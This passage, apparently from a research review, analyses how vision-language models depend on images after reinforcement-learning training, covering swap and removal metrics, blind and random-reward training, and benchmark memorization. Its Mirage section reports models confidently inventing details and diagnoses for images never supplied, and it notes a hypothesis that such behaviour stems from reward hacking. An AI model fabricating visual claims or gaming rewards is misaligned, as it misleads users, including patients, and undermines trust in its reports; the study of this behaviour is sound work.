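A third measure takes in the written reasoning. The *hallucinated visual reasoning rate* is the share of questions for which the reasoning makes a visual claim and yet the answer stays the same after the swap:

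hallucinated visual reasoning rate = share of questions with a visual claim and a_real = a_shuffled

A detector identifies visual claims by looking for words such as "visible", "left" or "irregular" in statements that add something to the question. In its appendix, *Beyond Accuracy* divides by only the responses with visual claims instead of all responses, which gives a much higher figure. For the untrained model, the rate is 38% when dividing by all responses, while the average share among responses with visual claims is 54.5%.

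The name of this measure overstates what it detects, because an answer that stays the same can still be based on the evidence. If a question asks whether the liver is normal, and both scans show a normal liver, a careful reader answers yes twice and describes each liver accurately, but the measure counts this as hallucinated reasoning.

The same problem affects image sensitivity. Zafar and colleagues treat a value below 50% as a sign that answers do not vary with the image. But suppose that a yes/no question has the answer yes for a share y of the images in a pool. Two images drawn at random from the pool then have different correct answers with probability

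2y(1 − y)

which never exceeds 50%. If y is 0.2, a model that reads every image perfectly has an image sensitivity of 32%.

The choice of replacement image also matters. In *Detect Before You Leap*, Miah, Haque and colleagues (2026) paired questions with mismatched images, some from the same field and some from a different one. A model asked about a chest X-ray should decline to answer if it is given a photograph of a street sign. If it is given another patient's chest X-ray, the question may still be answerable, and the model cannot tell from the image that it belongs to someone else. They acknowledge that some of their same-field mismatches may be answerable, but their scoring counts only a refusal as correct.

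### Three models, six questions

Suppose three models answer six yes/no questions about X-rays. The *reader* always answers correctly for the X-ray it is shown. The *flipper* changes its answer whenever the X-ray changes. The *guesser* always answers no, so the table leaves it out. All three answer no when the image is blank.

| Question | Correct for own image | Correct for swapped image | Reader, own → swapped | Flipper, own → swapped |
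|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | no | yes → no | yes → no |
| 2 | yes | yes | yes → yes | no → yes |
| 3 | no | no | no → no | no → yes |
| 4 | no | no | no → no | no → yes |
| 5 | no | no | no → no | yes → no |
| 6 | no | yes | no → yes | no → yes |

If every response includes a visual claim, the measures come out as follows.

| Measure | Reader | Flipper | Guesser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with own image | 100% | 67% | 67% |
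| Visual reliance score | 33 points | 33 points | 0 |
| Blank drop | 33 points | 0 | 0 |
| Image sensitivity | 33% | 100% | 0% |
| Hallucinated visual reasoning rate | 67% | 0% | 100% |
| Chance-corrected blind retention | 0.33 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The flipper scores best on image sensitivity and hallucination rate, although it gets a third of the questions wrong. It has the same blank drop and blind retention as the guesser, because "no" happens to be the correct answer as often as the flipper is right. Its visual reliance score is the same as the reader's.

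The disagreement between the two swap measures has a simple explanation. A swap can turn a correct answer into a wrong one, in which case the real image was a benefit, or a wrong answer into a correct one, in which case it was a harm. On yes/no questions every changed answer is one or the other, so

visual reliance score = benefit rate − harm rate

image sensitivity = benefit rate + harm rate

The reader has a benefit rate of 2/6 and a harm rate of 0, while the flipper has a benefit rate of 4/6 and a harm rate of 2/6. The difference between the two rates is 2/6 for both, but the flipper's sum is three times the reader's.

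The visual reliance score can therefore rise while image sensitivity falls, as Zafar and colleagues observed on one radiology benchmark after training with RLVR. They attribute the pattern to better text shortcuts. On yes/no questions, however, the pattern appears whenever harmful changes decrease by more than helpful ones, so a model that now reads images more consistently would also show it.

### Changing one fact

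A counterfactual pair avoids much of this ambiguity because the tester knows what should happen to the answer. In one of Ye and colleagues' generated scenes, the model must give the x-coordinate of the lowest point. That point, K8, is at (−1, −1), so the answer is −1. In the second image, K8 has moved to (6, −1) and everything else is unchanged. K8 is still the lowest point, so the answer is now 6.

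The model must answer both versions correctly to get credit. If C_j,a and C_j,b are 1 when the model is right about the two images of pair *j* and 0 when it is wrong, then over N pairs

pair accuracy = (1/N) Σ C_j,a × C_j,b

A predictor that ignores the image and always gives its most probable answer scores zero. It gives the same answer to both versions, so it gets at least one wrong, as it would on Goyal and colleagues' balanced pairs. At least one factor in each pair is then 0, so every pair's product is 0, and so is the average. If each image were scored separately, the same predictor could be right half the time.

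The proof assumes that the predictor does not pick its words at random. A predictor that does, giving the first correct answer with probability s and the second with probability t, solves the pair with probability s × t. Since s + t cannot exceed 1, that probability is at most one quarter, and it is far lower when many answers are plausible, as with coordinates.

When tested without images, Gemma-3 kept about three quarters of its free-form accuracy on ordinary questions from a common training set, and InternVL3-9B kept about half. But both scored zero on 600 pairs of coordinate plots.

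A low score with the images present is harder to interpret because the model may have used the images but misread them, as with the redrawn charts. A high score proves that something in the images affected the answers, but the cause might be an accidental difference between the twins. To guard against this, Ye and colleagues trained simple classifiers to distinguish the twins using features such as file size, and required that the classifiers do little better than chance. This check rules out only the cues those classifiers could find.

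Testing only pairs with different answers would also miss the flipper's errors. If each of the six questions above is treated as a pair, the flipper gets both answers right on questions 1 and 6, where the correct answer changes, but never on the other four, where it should stay the same. Ye and colleagues' scenes therefore include pairs in which the image changes but the answer does not.

### Confident answers about images that were never there

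In *Mirage* (March 2026), Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues applied the removal test to leading commercial models. They wrote 200 questions about images in 20 categories, from chest X-rays to license plates, and sent them without any image. GPT-5 judged each response. A response counted as a *mirage* unless it mentioned the missing image or expressed uncertainty.

All the models the researchers tested, including versions of GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, gave mirage responses more than 60% of the time on average. When the researchers added a common instruction to rely on the visual evidence, most models gave them 90% to 100% of the time. The models invented the details in these responses. For example, when asked to identify the tissue on the same nonexistent slide, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle.

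In a separate test, the researchers asked Gemini 3 Pro 200 times for a diagnosis from each of five kinds of medical image. "Normal" was among the most common results, but the model diagnosed disease far more often, including heart attacks and melanoma. The prompts falsely stated that an image was attached, so its answers partly reflected that statement. The same statement also raised mirage rates in the companies' chat apps, which otherwise detected missing images more often than the programming interfaces did.

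Miah and colleagues found similar behavior in newer models. They calculated their published mirage rates over all inputs, including the quarter that had the right image, so the rates cannot exceed 75%. Over only the blank and mismatched inputs, the rates are 76% for Claude Opus 4.8, 92% for Kimi-K3 and 97% for GPT-5.4. When prompted to classify the image as well as answer, the models wrongly accepted only 15%, 16% and 24% of these inputs. They could evidently recognize most bad inputs, but rarely mentioned them unprompted. A low rate can also be misleading. For example, Phi-3.5-Vision achieved one by labeling nearly every image as unrelated.

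### Benchmark scores without the images

Asadi and colleagues also ran four models on six image and video benchmarks with the visual input removed. They defined the mirage score as accuracy without the input divided by accuracy with it. The models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy on average, and individual benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99%, with medical ones at the upper end. The Decoder's *AI models confidently describe images they never saw* attributes only the remaining 20% to 30% of the accuracy to the images.

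The mirage score, which is accuracy without images divided by accuracy with them, does not correct for chance. On MMMU-Pro, a set of 1,730 four-option questions from academic subjects, GPT-5.1 scored 76.0% with images and 47.9% without, a mirage score of 63%. Random guessing would score 25%. Subtracting that from both accuracies gives a corrected retention of (47.9 − 25)/(76.0 − 25), or 45%.

Asadi and colleagues stress that accuracy without images was always higher than the accuracy that images added. Here, accuracy without images was 47.9 points, and images added 28.1. But subtracting chance reduces the first figure to 22.9 points, which is less than the images added. The prompts also required an answer to every question, so these scores do not show how often the models would have declined to answer.

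The result on chest X-rays does not depend on this correction. The researchers fine-tuned a text-only language model with three billion parameters on 100,000 questions from ReXVQA, a large chest X-ray benchmark, with the images removed. On a held-out test set, it beat every frontier model they compared and outscored the average radiologist by more than 10%. The questions must therefore contain strong patterns that are unrelated to the X-rays. But the model was trained on questions from the benchmark, so its success does not show that the other models relied on the same patterns.

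### Telling a model to guess

To find questions that don't need an image, benchmark designers often tell a model that the image is missing and ask for its best guess. Asadi and colleagues compared this with simply leaving the image out. GPT-5.1 did worse on all three benchmarks when told to guess. On MMMU-Pro it did worse in 23 of 30 subjects, better in five and equally well in two.

They suggest that a model behaving as though an image exists uses patterns that it does not use when asked to guess without one. The evidence for two separate modes is weak, since the added instruction also asked for a reason and may have changed the model's approach in other ways. There is stronger evidence that asking a model to guess can underestimate how many questions it can answer without the image.

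### Cleaning a benchmark

A proposed remedy, B-Clean, is to run every candidate model without images and delete each question that at least one of them answers correctly. The models then answer the remaining questions with images. When B-Clean was applied to three models, it removed about three quarters of the questions in each benchmark.

| Benchmark | Questions kept | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
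|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro | 428 of 1,730 | 76.0% → 67.1% | 68.0% → 68.2% | 81.0% → 72.8% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | 514 of 2,000 | 65.5% → 41.1% | 65.9% → 39.1% | 77.8% → 52.3% |
| MicroVQA | 240 of 1,042 | 61.5% → 15.4% | 63.5% → 22.1% | 68.8% → 23.2% |

The models' ranking changed on the first two. Asadi and colleagues take this as a sign that answers reached without vision had inflated some of the original scores. They caution that the new scores are comparable only among the models used for the cleaning.

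The method also deletes many sound questions. If three models guess independently on a four-option question, at least one is right with probability 1 − 0.75³, or 58%. B-Clean would discard more than half of a benchmark in which every question required the image. Every model's image-free answer to the remaining questions was wrong, so a model that repeats its answer when shown the image will be wrong again. This may help explain why GPT-5.1 scored 15.4% on MicroVQA, whose questions have at most five options, so that random guessing would score at least 20%. The fall in scores therefore does not measure how much of the original accuracy came from text.

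### What remains hidden when the image is present

The removal tests only show what a model does without an image, while the usual concern is whether it uses the image it has. Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mirage Probes* that the model's output alone cannot show this. If a model gives one confident answer without the image and another with it, it may have read the image, or the image may merely have prompted a different guess.

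They instead looked for signs in the internal activations of two open models. They labeled a response mirage-like if the model gave the same answer in similar words without the image, and non-mirage-like if it expressed uncertainty or declined to answer without the image. Simple classifiers trained on activations recorded with the image present told the two apart well above chance, with up to 75% accuracy in one set of tests. Classifiers that used the difference between activations with and without the image reached 97%. The higher figure is less surprising because the labels also depend on what the model did without the image. The labels are only a proxy, because a model that reads an image correctly but could have guessed the same answer counts as mirage-like.

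Ben-Levi and colleagues hypothesize that some mirages come from textual patterns and others from a false image that the model constructs internally. To estimate the help from text, they measure how much the question raises the log-probability of the correct answer, compared with a prompt that asks only "What is the answer?" For one model, the average was +1.20 on MMMU-Pro and −0.41 on VQA-RAD, a radiology benchmark. The model still gave mirage-like responses on VQA-RAD, where the wording did not help on average, which is consistent with their hypothesis.

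They also suggest that both kinds arise from reward hacking during reinforcement learning, but they did not compare models before and after such training. Asadi and colleagues did not make that comparison either, since they tested finished models. Some newer versions had higher mirage rates than older ones, but successive versions can differ in many other ways, and the text-only X-ray model learned by supervised fine-tuning. *Mirage* therefore does not show that reinforcement learning is the cause. Asadi and colleagues hypothesize more broadly that models trained to produce the correct next words can do so in the easiest way, using what they already know, and they call for controlled training experiments to test this.

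## What is still learned when images are hidden or rewards are random

The tests in the previous section examine a model after training. To find out what in the training caused the improvement, researchers have to change the training and see how much of the improvement remains. Blind training hides the images but still rewards correct answers. Another control leaves the questions intact but assigns rewards at random, regardless of whether the answers are right. Both have produced surprisingly large gains.

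### Geometry without diagrams

Ye and colleagues trained four versions of their three-billion-parameter model on the same geometry questions, with the same reward and the same 100 steps of GRPO. The versions differed only in what accompanied each question, which was the real diagram, a caption derived from it, a gray canvas or nothing. Training did not change the part of the model that encodes images. Before this training, the model scored 17.5% on the test with real diagrams, 9.0% with gray canvases and 6.8% with no image. The table gives each version's gain over those scores in percentage points, averaged over three runs.

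| Beside the question in training | Gain with real diagrams at test | Gain with gray canvases at test | Gain with no image at test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real diagram | +23.8 | +1.9 | +3.6 |
| Caption | +17.1 | +2.4 | +3.7 |
| Nothing | +13.7 | +1.5 | +4.4 |
| Gray canvas | +12.5 | +1.4 | +3.2 |

Training with gray canvases recovered 52% of the gain from real diagrams, training with no image recovered 57%, and training with captions recovered 72%. This suggests that the gray-canvas and no-image runs fell short partly because they lacked information from the diagrams that words can also convey. In a larger model, with seven billion parameters, gray canvases recovered 78% of the gain, with a 95% interval from 64% to 92%.

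Part of any such gain could come from the model learning to write its answer where the checker reads it. Ye and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison on the 497 questions for which the untrained model already gave a readable answer. The blind runs still recovered 51% of the gain with gray canvases and 54% with no image.

### Why the gain still needs the diagram

No version of the model gained as much as five points when the test diagrams were removed, even if it had been trained without diagrams. As the first section noted, training on problems with hidden diagrams can improve how a model uses visual information. A small calculation shows how this produces the pattern in the table.

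Suppose the model extracts the necessary facts from a diagram with probability e and solves the problem from those facts with probability s. Ignoring lucky guesses,

accuracy = e × s

Suppose that before training, the chance e of extracting the needed facts from a diagram is 0.5, and the chance s of solving the problem from those facts is 0.35. Accuracy is then 17.5%. Blind training gives no practice at extracting facts, so e stays at 0.5, but it might raise s to 0.6. Accuracy on a test with real diagrams then rises to 30%, about what the gray-canvas runs achieved. On a test without diagrams, e is zero, so accuracy is zero whatever the value of s. The values of e and s are invented to match the observed scores, but any task that needs both steps behaves this way.

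In practice the two steps are harder to separate. Ye and colleagues also tested the trained models on counterfactual pairs. In one task, the image marks a location and the model only has to read off the value there. Pair accuracy on this task rose by 14.3 points after training with real diagrams, 13.8 after training with gray canvases and 10.8 after training with no image. The task is impossible without looking at the image, yet training without real diagrams produced most of the gain. An improvement on a visual task therefore does not prove that the model learned it from images. The model may have become better at turning what it sees into a properly stated answer.

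A similar pattern appeared with a different training set, ViRL39K, and a harder task, in which the model must find a point that the question describes only by a relation such as "the lowest". Small models improved by about 4 to 10 points, and the versions trained with images hidden finished within 4 points of the version trained with visible images.

### Physics problems in four versions

If training with images improves visual skill, the improvement should be largest on the problems that demand the most from the image. Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SeePhys Pro*, built a benchmark that can check this. Annotators rewrote each of 1,000 physics problems in four versions that share the same physical system and the same answer:

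- The text-only version describes everything in words.
- The structure version moves the layout, such as the wiring of a circuit, into a diagram.
- The labeled version also moves the quantities into the diagram, such as which resistor has which value.
- The rendered version puts the whole problem, including a handwritten statement, into a single image.

Across 15 existing models, average accuracy fell from 49.2% on the text-only version to 35.8% on the rendered version. The largest drop, 7.4 points, came when the quantities were moved into the diagram. A group of 100 Chinese high-school students scored 54.0% on the text-only version and 56.0% on the rendered version, so the images did not make the problems harder for them.

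Xiang and colleagues then trained a four-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-VL-4B, on about 8,000 other physics problems, which a language model had selected because they seemed to require their images. They trained it once with the original images (the normal run) and once with every image replaced by a black one (the blind run). They tested both trained models with ordinary images. The last column below is accuracy on the rendered version divided by accuracy on the text-only version.

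| Model | Text only | Rendered | Gap | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 9.9% | 6.4% | 3.5 points | 65% |
| After normal training | 18.3% | 10.8% | 7.5 points | 59% |
| After blind training | 20.9% | 13.0% | 7.9 points | 62% |

The blind run did better on both versions. The gap between text and image roughly doubled in both runs, but the product formula above predicts a wider gap even if visual skill stays the same. If training multiplies the chance of solving a problem by the same factor in every version, it multiplies the gap by that factor too. The rise in text-only accuracy would by itself widen the gap from 3.5 points to 6.5 in the normal run and 7.4 in the blind run. That leaves about one point unexplained in the normal run and half a point in the blind run, which is weak evidence of a loss of visual skill. The results do support Xiang and colleagues' more modest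 conclusion that training raised accuracy without closing the gap and that most of the gain probably came from better general problem solving.

Results on other benchmarks were mixed. On MathVerse and MMK12, two sets of mathematics problems with diagrams, the blind runs often matched the normal ones and sometimes slightly exceeded them. On the physics benchmarks PhyX and OlympiadBench, the four-billion-parameter model did clearly better with normal training, so it did learn something useful from the images there. These comparisons use each run's best score during training, which overstates the performance of runs whose scores fluctuate.

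### How an unsolvable question can still teach

A problem that asks for the acceleration of a block "on the incline shown" has no definite answer without the figure. But a model can still tell from the text that the problem involves an incline, and the text may also include the mass, the friction and four answer options. A model that assumes an angle of 30 degrees will sometimes be right, and the reward then reinforces the guess along with the correct choice of physical law and the algebra that followed. Xiang and colleagues make the general point that a single problem may be unsolvable without its image while a large collection of such problems still contains patterns that a model can learn.

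With the images hidden and a quarter of the text deleted from the training problems, training still raised Qwen3-VL-4B's best MathVerse score by about 26.6 points. With all the text deleted, the gain was nearly zero. On MMK12, the gain fell from about 19 points to less than one. Deleting only one kind of text, such as the formulas, numbers or answer options, usually reduced the gain without removing it. The answer options mattered most in mathematics, while in physics no single kind of text accounted for the effect.

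Xiang and colleagues conclude that gains from training without images depend on leftover cues in the text. They are surely right that the gains depend on the text, since a model with neither text nor images has nothing to learn from. But deleting the text removes useful practice in reasoning as well as shortcuts, because the model can't learn to apply Newton's second law from an empty question. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much of the gain is guesswork.

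Xiang and colleagues also tested two simpler explanations for the gain. To check whether it came from something peculiar to training on black images, they hid between 10% and 90% of the training images. They found early gains at every level, with no steady rise as they hid more. To check whether it came from learning the answer format, they measured how much accuracy rose in a seven-billion-parameter model after the format reward had reached 90% of its maximum. On MMK12, accuracy still rose by 21.2 points with normal training and 19.1 with blind training. On MathVerse, it rose by 9.6 and 3.9 points respectively, so the images made more of a difference to the later gains there.

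### Rewards decided by a coin toss

In blind training, the reward still depends on whether the model's guess is right. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) removed that dependence. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a language model specialized in mathematics, with GRPO and gave each answer a reward of 1 with probability one half, regardless of its content. Accuracy on MATH-500, a standard set of 500 mathematics problems, rose by 21.4 percentage points from 49.4%. Rewarding correct answers raised it by 29.1 points. Even rewarding the model only when it gave a particular wrong answer raised it by 24.1 points.

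The two-strategy formula from earlier in the report predicts no such improvement. When a coin toss decides the reward, every way of answering earns it half the time, so a equals g and the average push is zero. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of unreliable rewards and finds the same theoretical prediction, that a reward without information should make a model drift. In one of those studies, a general-purpose Qwen model reached 72% on MATH-500 when the rewards were reversed on 40% of the questions, close to the 76% it reached with clean rewards. When the rewards were reversed on half the questions, so that they carried no information on average, the model did not learn.

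Shao and colleagues found the main clue in the model's habit of writing code. Before any reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its MATH-500 answers, although it could not run the code and had to predict the output itself. It was right in 60.9% of the answers with code and 28.0% of those without. During training with random rewards, the share of answers with code rose as high as 95.6%.

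If each approach's success rate had stayed the same, that shift alone would have raised accuracy to 0.956 × 60.9% + 0.044 × 28.0%, or about 59%. This is a gain of 10 points, roughly half the gain from random rewards. The estimate assumes that code works as well on the problems the model used to solve in words as it does on the rest. Shao and colleagues also showed that the habit itself affects accuracy. When they made the untrained model begin every answer with a sentence saying it would use Python, its score rose by 15 points. The same sentence lowered the score of an eight-billion-parameter Llama model by 21.6 points.

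Random rewards did not help every model. Llama and OLMo models mostly stayed flat or got worse, so Shao and colleagues warned against testing new training methods only on Qwen models, as many research groups had done.

### Clipping as a hidden preference

Rewards decided by a coin toss don't favor any answer, so the preference for code must have come from something else. Shao and colleagues suggested that it came from GRPO's clipping rule, which typically removes the incentive to move a token's probability outside the range of 0.8 to 1.2 times what it was when the model wrote the answer.

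Within that range, random upward and downward pushes cancel on average. Above it, only downward pushes count, so the token's probability tends to fall back, and below it, only upward pushes count, so the probability tends to rise again. A token with a probability of 0.5 can leave the range below 0.4 or above 0.6. A token with a probability of 0.85 would have to exceed 1.02 to leave at the top, which is impossible, so it can only leave at the bottom, where upward pushes tend to raise it again. Over many updates, clipping therefore strengthens whatever the model already writes with confidence.

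When Shao and colleagues turned clipping off in three different ways, the robust improvement disappeared. But the runs without clipping were unstable, and some improved by chance. Shao and colleagues still present clipping as the explanation in the February 2026 revision of their paper, and in their warning about Qwen they write that such gains do not reflect real improvements in capability.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, repeated the experiment with similar settings and got nearly the opposite result. Accuracy often rose without clipping and sometimes fell with it. Clipping affected about 0.1% of tokens, and they calculated that the ordinary part of the update was at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. This size difference doesn't rule out the clipping account, because with random rewards the ordinary part averages out to zero, so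 a much smaller correction that always points in the same direction could still have a larger effect over hundreds of steps. The conflicting training runs are stronger evidence against the clipping account.

### Remembered test questions

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, suspected that Qwen had been trained on the MATH-500 test problems. They gave models the first 60% of each problem and let them continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the remaining text exactly in 54.6% of cases and answered correctly from the partial problem in 53.6%. The figures for an eight-billion-parameter Llama model were 3.8% and 2.4%. On LiveMathBench, a newer set of problems, Qwen's figures dropped to 0% and 2%.

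Shao and colleagues' own results offer slight evidence of the same thing. On the 2024 AIME competition, random rewards raised accuracy by 10.2 points and correct rewards by 15.3. On the 2025 competition, which took place after the developers had collected the models' training data, the substitute rewards changed accuracy by between −0.4 and +4.5 points, and correct rewards did clearly better.

To get a test that no model could have memorized, Wu and colleagues wrote a program that generates random arithmetic expressions from whole numbers up to 100 and their fractions, squares and cubes. They called the result *RandomCalculation*. Models almost never got the long decimal answers exactly right, so the researchers gave partial credit for near misses. If the model's answer is x and the correct one is y, the reward is

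r = 1 − 0.5 × min(|x − y|, 1) − 0.5 × min(|x − y| / (|y| + ε), 1)

where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. An answer of 100.2 instead of 100 would earn about 0.90.

With this reward, Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved steadily on expressions with five and ten steps, and its average answer eventually beat the best of 16 attempts by the untrained model. Random rewards made training unstable and gave no reliable improvement. Rewards that favored wrong answers quickly ruined the model's performance. Wu and colleagues concluded that the gains on MATH-500 came from memory.

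The test is informative, but it changes more than whether the model could have memorized the answers. The correct reward gave finely graded feedback while the random reward was all or nothing, and each run had only 700 training problems. Qwen also has few confident habits in long decimal arithmetic for training to strengthen, whether or not they come from memory. Wu and colleagues' own explanation relies on both memory and clipping. They argue that the model gives remembered answers a high probability, which clipping then raises further.

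They also found that the starting score was misleadingly low because the standard chat template, the fixed text that surrounds each question, considerably hurt the untrained Qwen model's performance. Without the template, the untrained model did about as well as the trained one, so much of the apparent gain came from adapting to the template. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu raise a related objection to claims that reinforcement learning improves reasoning. They argue that the trained model should at least beat the untrained model when the untrained model is given a few worked examples in its prompt, which requires no training.

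Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, looked for signs of memorization inside the model. As they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with incorrect rewards, it assigned higher probability to the correct MATH-500 answers but lower probability to the text as a whole. In Llama and OLMo, both probabilities fell. Yan and colleagues traced the effect in Qwen to layers 18 to 20 and could raise or lower its performance on questions they suspected had leaked by adjusting particular units. This is good evidence that the effect was specific to the model and the test. However, their labels assume part of the conclusion, because they treated a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards.

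### Stronger models and steadier training

Chen and colleagues proposed that the strength of the model matters more than its memory. Suppose that n of the G answers in a group are correct. A correct reward would give the correct answers a combined push of n(G − n)/G, before GRPO divides by the standard deviation. Random rewards reduce that push by rewarding some wrong answers and leaving some right ones unrewarded. They show that the average reduction is also n(G − n)/G. In a group of 16, the average reduction is 4 when 8 answers are correct and 1.75 when 14 are, and the reduction varies less from group to group when 14 are correct.

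This explains why strong models train more smoothly under random rewards, but not why they improve. The average damage always cancels the entire push towards correct answers that a correct reward would have supplied. Chen and colleagues also prove that rewarding wrong answers causes a smaller part of the damage in stronger models, but the average push is still zero.

Their experiments are more persuasive than the formula. A Llama model that had learned from the outputs of a stronger reasoning model improved under random rewards. In one run without clipping, its accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps, before training broke down near step 150. A small Qwen mathematics model did not improve as much. When Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on harder competition problems, its accuracy fluctuated with little improvement.

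So the effect is not unique to Qwen, and exposure to the test is not enough to produce it. Exposure may still be necessary, though. Chen and colleagues note that the Llama model's base and its teacher both show signs of contamination on MATH-500, so memorization could explain its improvement.

### New arithmetic problems and an older OLMo

The most recent evidence complicates all of these accounts. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) took copies of a seven-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model saved at different points in its original training and trained each one with reinforcement learning on newly generated arithmetic word problems.

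At the end of general pretraining, the model gained 79.5 points on average from correct rewards and only 4.3 from random ones. It then went through mid-training, a shorter phase with selected, more task-focused data. After just five billion words and word fragments of this phase, random rewards raised average accuracy by 26.8 points from a starting point of 13.5%. Four of the eight runs reached between 59.0% and 77.5%, and the other four ended far lower. The effect appeared and disappeared over the course of mid-training. Across twelve copies of the model from this phase, the average change ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points and exceeded 10 points in only three.

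The earlier finding that random rewards fail on OLMo therefore does not hold at every stage of its development. The problems were new, so the model could not have memorized their answers, although the mid-training data may have prepared it for that kind of problem.

Mao and colleagues also tested the claim that better answers during training explain the gains. They stored answers with random rewards and trained two OLMo checkpoints on the same material, an earlier one from the end of pretraining and a later one from early mid-training. With answers written by the later checkpoint, the earlier one gained 2.9 points on average and the later one 13.7. With answers written by the earlier checkpoint, the gains were 0.6 and 4.5 points. Both checkpoints were trained on the same number of rewarded wrong answers, so the difference between them must lie in the models themselves.

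In another experiment, Mao and colleagues removed both the questions and the information in the reward. They replaced every training question with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a math problem and show the reasoning. In the best of 32 runs, accuracy on real problems rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. When they removed the instruction too, accuracy stayed between 14.5% and 23%. The best run is a generous measure, because picking it out requires knowing the correct answers. Still, it shows that a model can become much better at arithmetic without seeing any arithmetic problems in that training or any sign of which answers are right. Mao and colleagues acknowledge that the model may simply have settled on a more reliable way of writing out solutions it could already produce.

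As of late 2026, memorization is a good explanation for much of Qwen's gain on MATH-500, but it doesn't explain OLMo's gain on new arithmetic well. The role of clipping is unsettled because two groups turned it off and got different results. The competing accounts all place the cause in the starting model, whether in its habits, memorized content or skills. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, likewise link the success of reinforcement learning to whether the original model already assigns enough probability to the desired behavior.

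### From a blind gain to a claim about images

The random-reward experiments used problems without images, but they affect how to interpret the blind runs. Ye and colleagues trained Qwen vision-language models, as did Xiang and colleagues, so some of their blind gains may come from habits that almost any reward would have strengthened. A run with gray canvases and random rewards would show how much of the gains came from such habits.

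When training on gray canvases recovers 52% of a gain, it doesn't follow that the images account for the other 48%. Suppose that training with real diagrams raises the chance of extracting the facts from 0.50 to 0.59 and the chance of solving the problem from 0.35 to 0.70. Under the product formula, accuracy then rises from 17.5% to 41.3%, a gain of 23.8 points. Better solving alone would have added 17.5 points and better extraction alone about 3. The remaining 3 points exist only because both improved, so there is no correct way to divide them between the two. A blind run does show that a gain of a certain size is possible without any evidence in training, so a developer who sees a gain of that size cannot attribute it to the images.

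A blind gain is not evidence that training with real images damages a model's visual skill. Showing damage requires testing the same skill before and after training. Ye and colleagues ran such a test, in which the model must locate a point named in the question and read its coordinate. After 100 steps with real diagrams, the smaller model's pair accuracy had changed by +1.8 points, too little to count as a change by the standard they had set in advance. The larger model improved by 3.5 points (interval 1.3 to 5.8), while its blind counterpart showed no clear improvement. Real images had taught the larger model something about locating points, even though gray canvases could reproduce 78% of its gain in geometry.

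The clearest losses in these short runs came from training without images. Before training, the small model solved about 273 of the 600 pairs. Each of the three small models trained on gray canvases lost 45 to 51 of these pairs but gained others. Within the lost pairs, all three models got the same 40 images wrong and gave the same wrong answer on 39 of them. On 29 of those 39, at least one model trained with real diagrams made the same mistake, so the content of the training images is very unlikely to be the cause. With real images, the skill fell below its starting level only in much longer runs, which also allowed the image encoder to change.

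## Vision-language models whose accuracy rises as their use of images falls

A model that improves without seeing its training images may still use images as well as it did before. Some researchers make the stronger claim that outcome-rewarded training weakens a model's existing use of images even as its benchmark score rises. Ye and colleagues tested this claim in geometry, and Zafar and colleagues tested it in medicine. Other researchers have found that models use the image less as a long answer goes on, which can happen whether or not training has changed anything.

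### Four hundred steps of geometry

In Ye and colleagues' short runs, the three-billion-parameter model was about as good at locating a named point and reading its coordinate after 100 steps of training with real diagrams as it was before. They then trained the same model for 400 steps in two independent runs, also with real diagrams. The table gives its accuracy on 601 held-out geometry questions and its pair accuracy on the 600 pairs of coordinate plots.

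| Step | Geometry, run A | Geometry, run B | Coordinate pairs, run A | Coordinate pairs, run B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17.5% | 17.5% | 45.5% | 45.5% |
| 100 | 43.1% | 42.8% | 47.7% | 46.5% |
| 150 | 46.3% | 44.6% | 46.5% | 46.8% |
| 200 | 48.3% | 49.6% | 45.0% | 44.7% |
| 300 | 46.4% | 44.9% | 44.0% | 40.0% |
| 400 | 43.6% | 45.3% | 40.7% | 41.3% |

By step 400, geometry accuracy had risen by 26 points in run A and 28 in run B, while pair accuracy had fallen by 4.8 points in run A (95% interval 1.7 to 8.2) and 4.2 in run B (0.5 to 7.8). Both intervals exclude zero, though run B's does so only narrowly. Ye and colleagues call this loss *grounding corrosion*.

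The intermediate rows, however, show that nearly all of the geometry gain came in the first 100 steps, when pair accuracy was flat or slightly up. Geometry accuracy peaked at step 200, when pair accuracy was within a point of its starting value. Both scores then drifted down. A developer who kept the checkpoint with the best geometry score would therefore have lost almost no grounding.

Between steps 100 and 400 of run A, pair accuracy fell by 7.0 points while the geometry score changed by only three questions out of 601, so a developer who let the run finish would have had little warning of the decline. Although the geometry score was nearly the same, 137 questions had switched between right and wrong.

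Ye and colleagues caution that their long runs differed from the short ones in having more steps, an image encoder that training could change, an unfiltered set of questions and a different reward implementation. The experiment can't isolate which difference caused the loss. But at step 100, pair accuracy had risen by 2.2 and 1.0 points, similar to the 1.8-point rise in the short runs with a frozen encoder. The other three differences had done no visible harm by then, so the extra steps were probably necessary for the loss. Nobody has shown whether 400 steps with a frozen encoder would also have produced it.

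### What the wrong answers look like

A fall in pair accuracy could mean that the model guesses more often, or that it still uses the plot but reads it less precisely. One clue is that the three small models trained on gray canvases lost many of the same pairs and usually gave the same wrong answers. Of the 59 pairs that at least one of these models lost, all three lost 39 (66%). Random sets of the same sizes would have shared only about 1% of their combined pairs.

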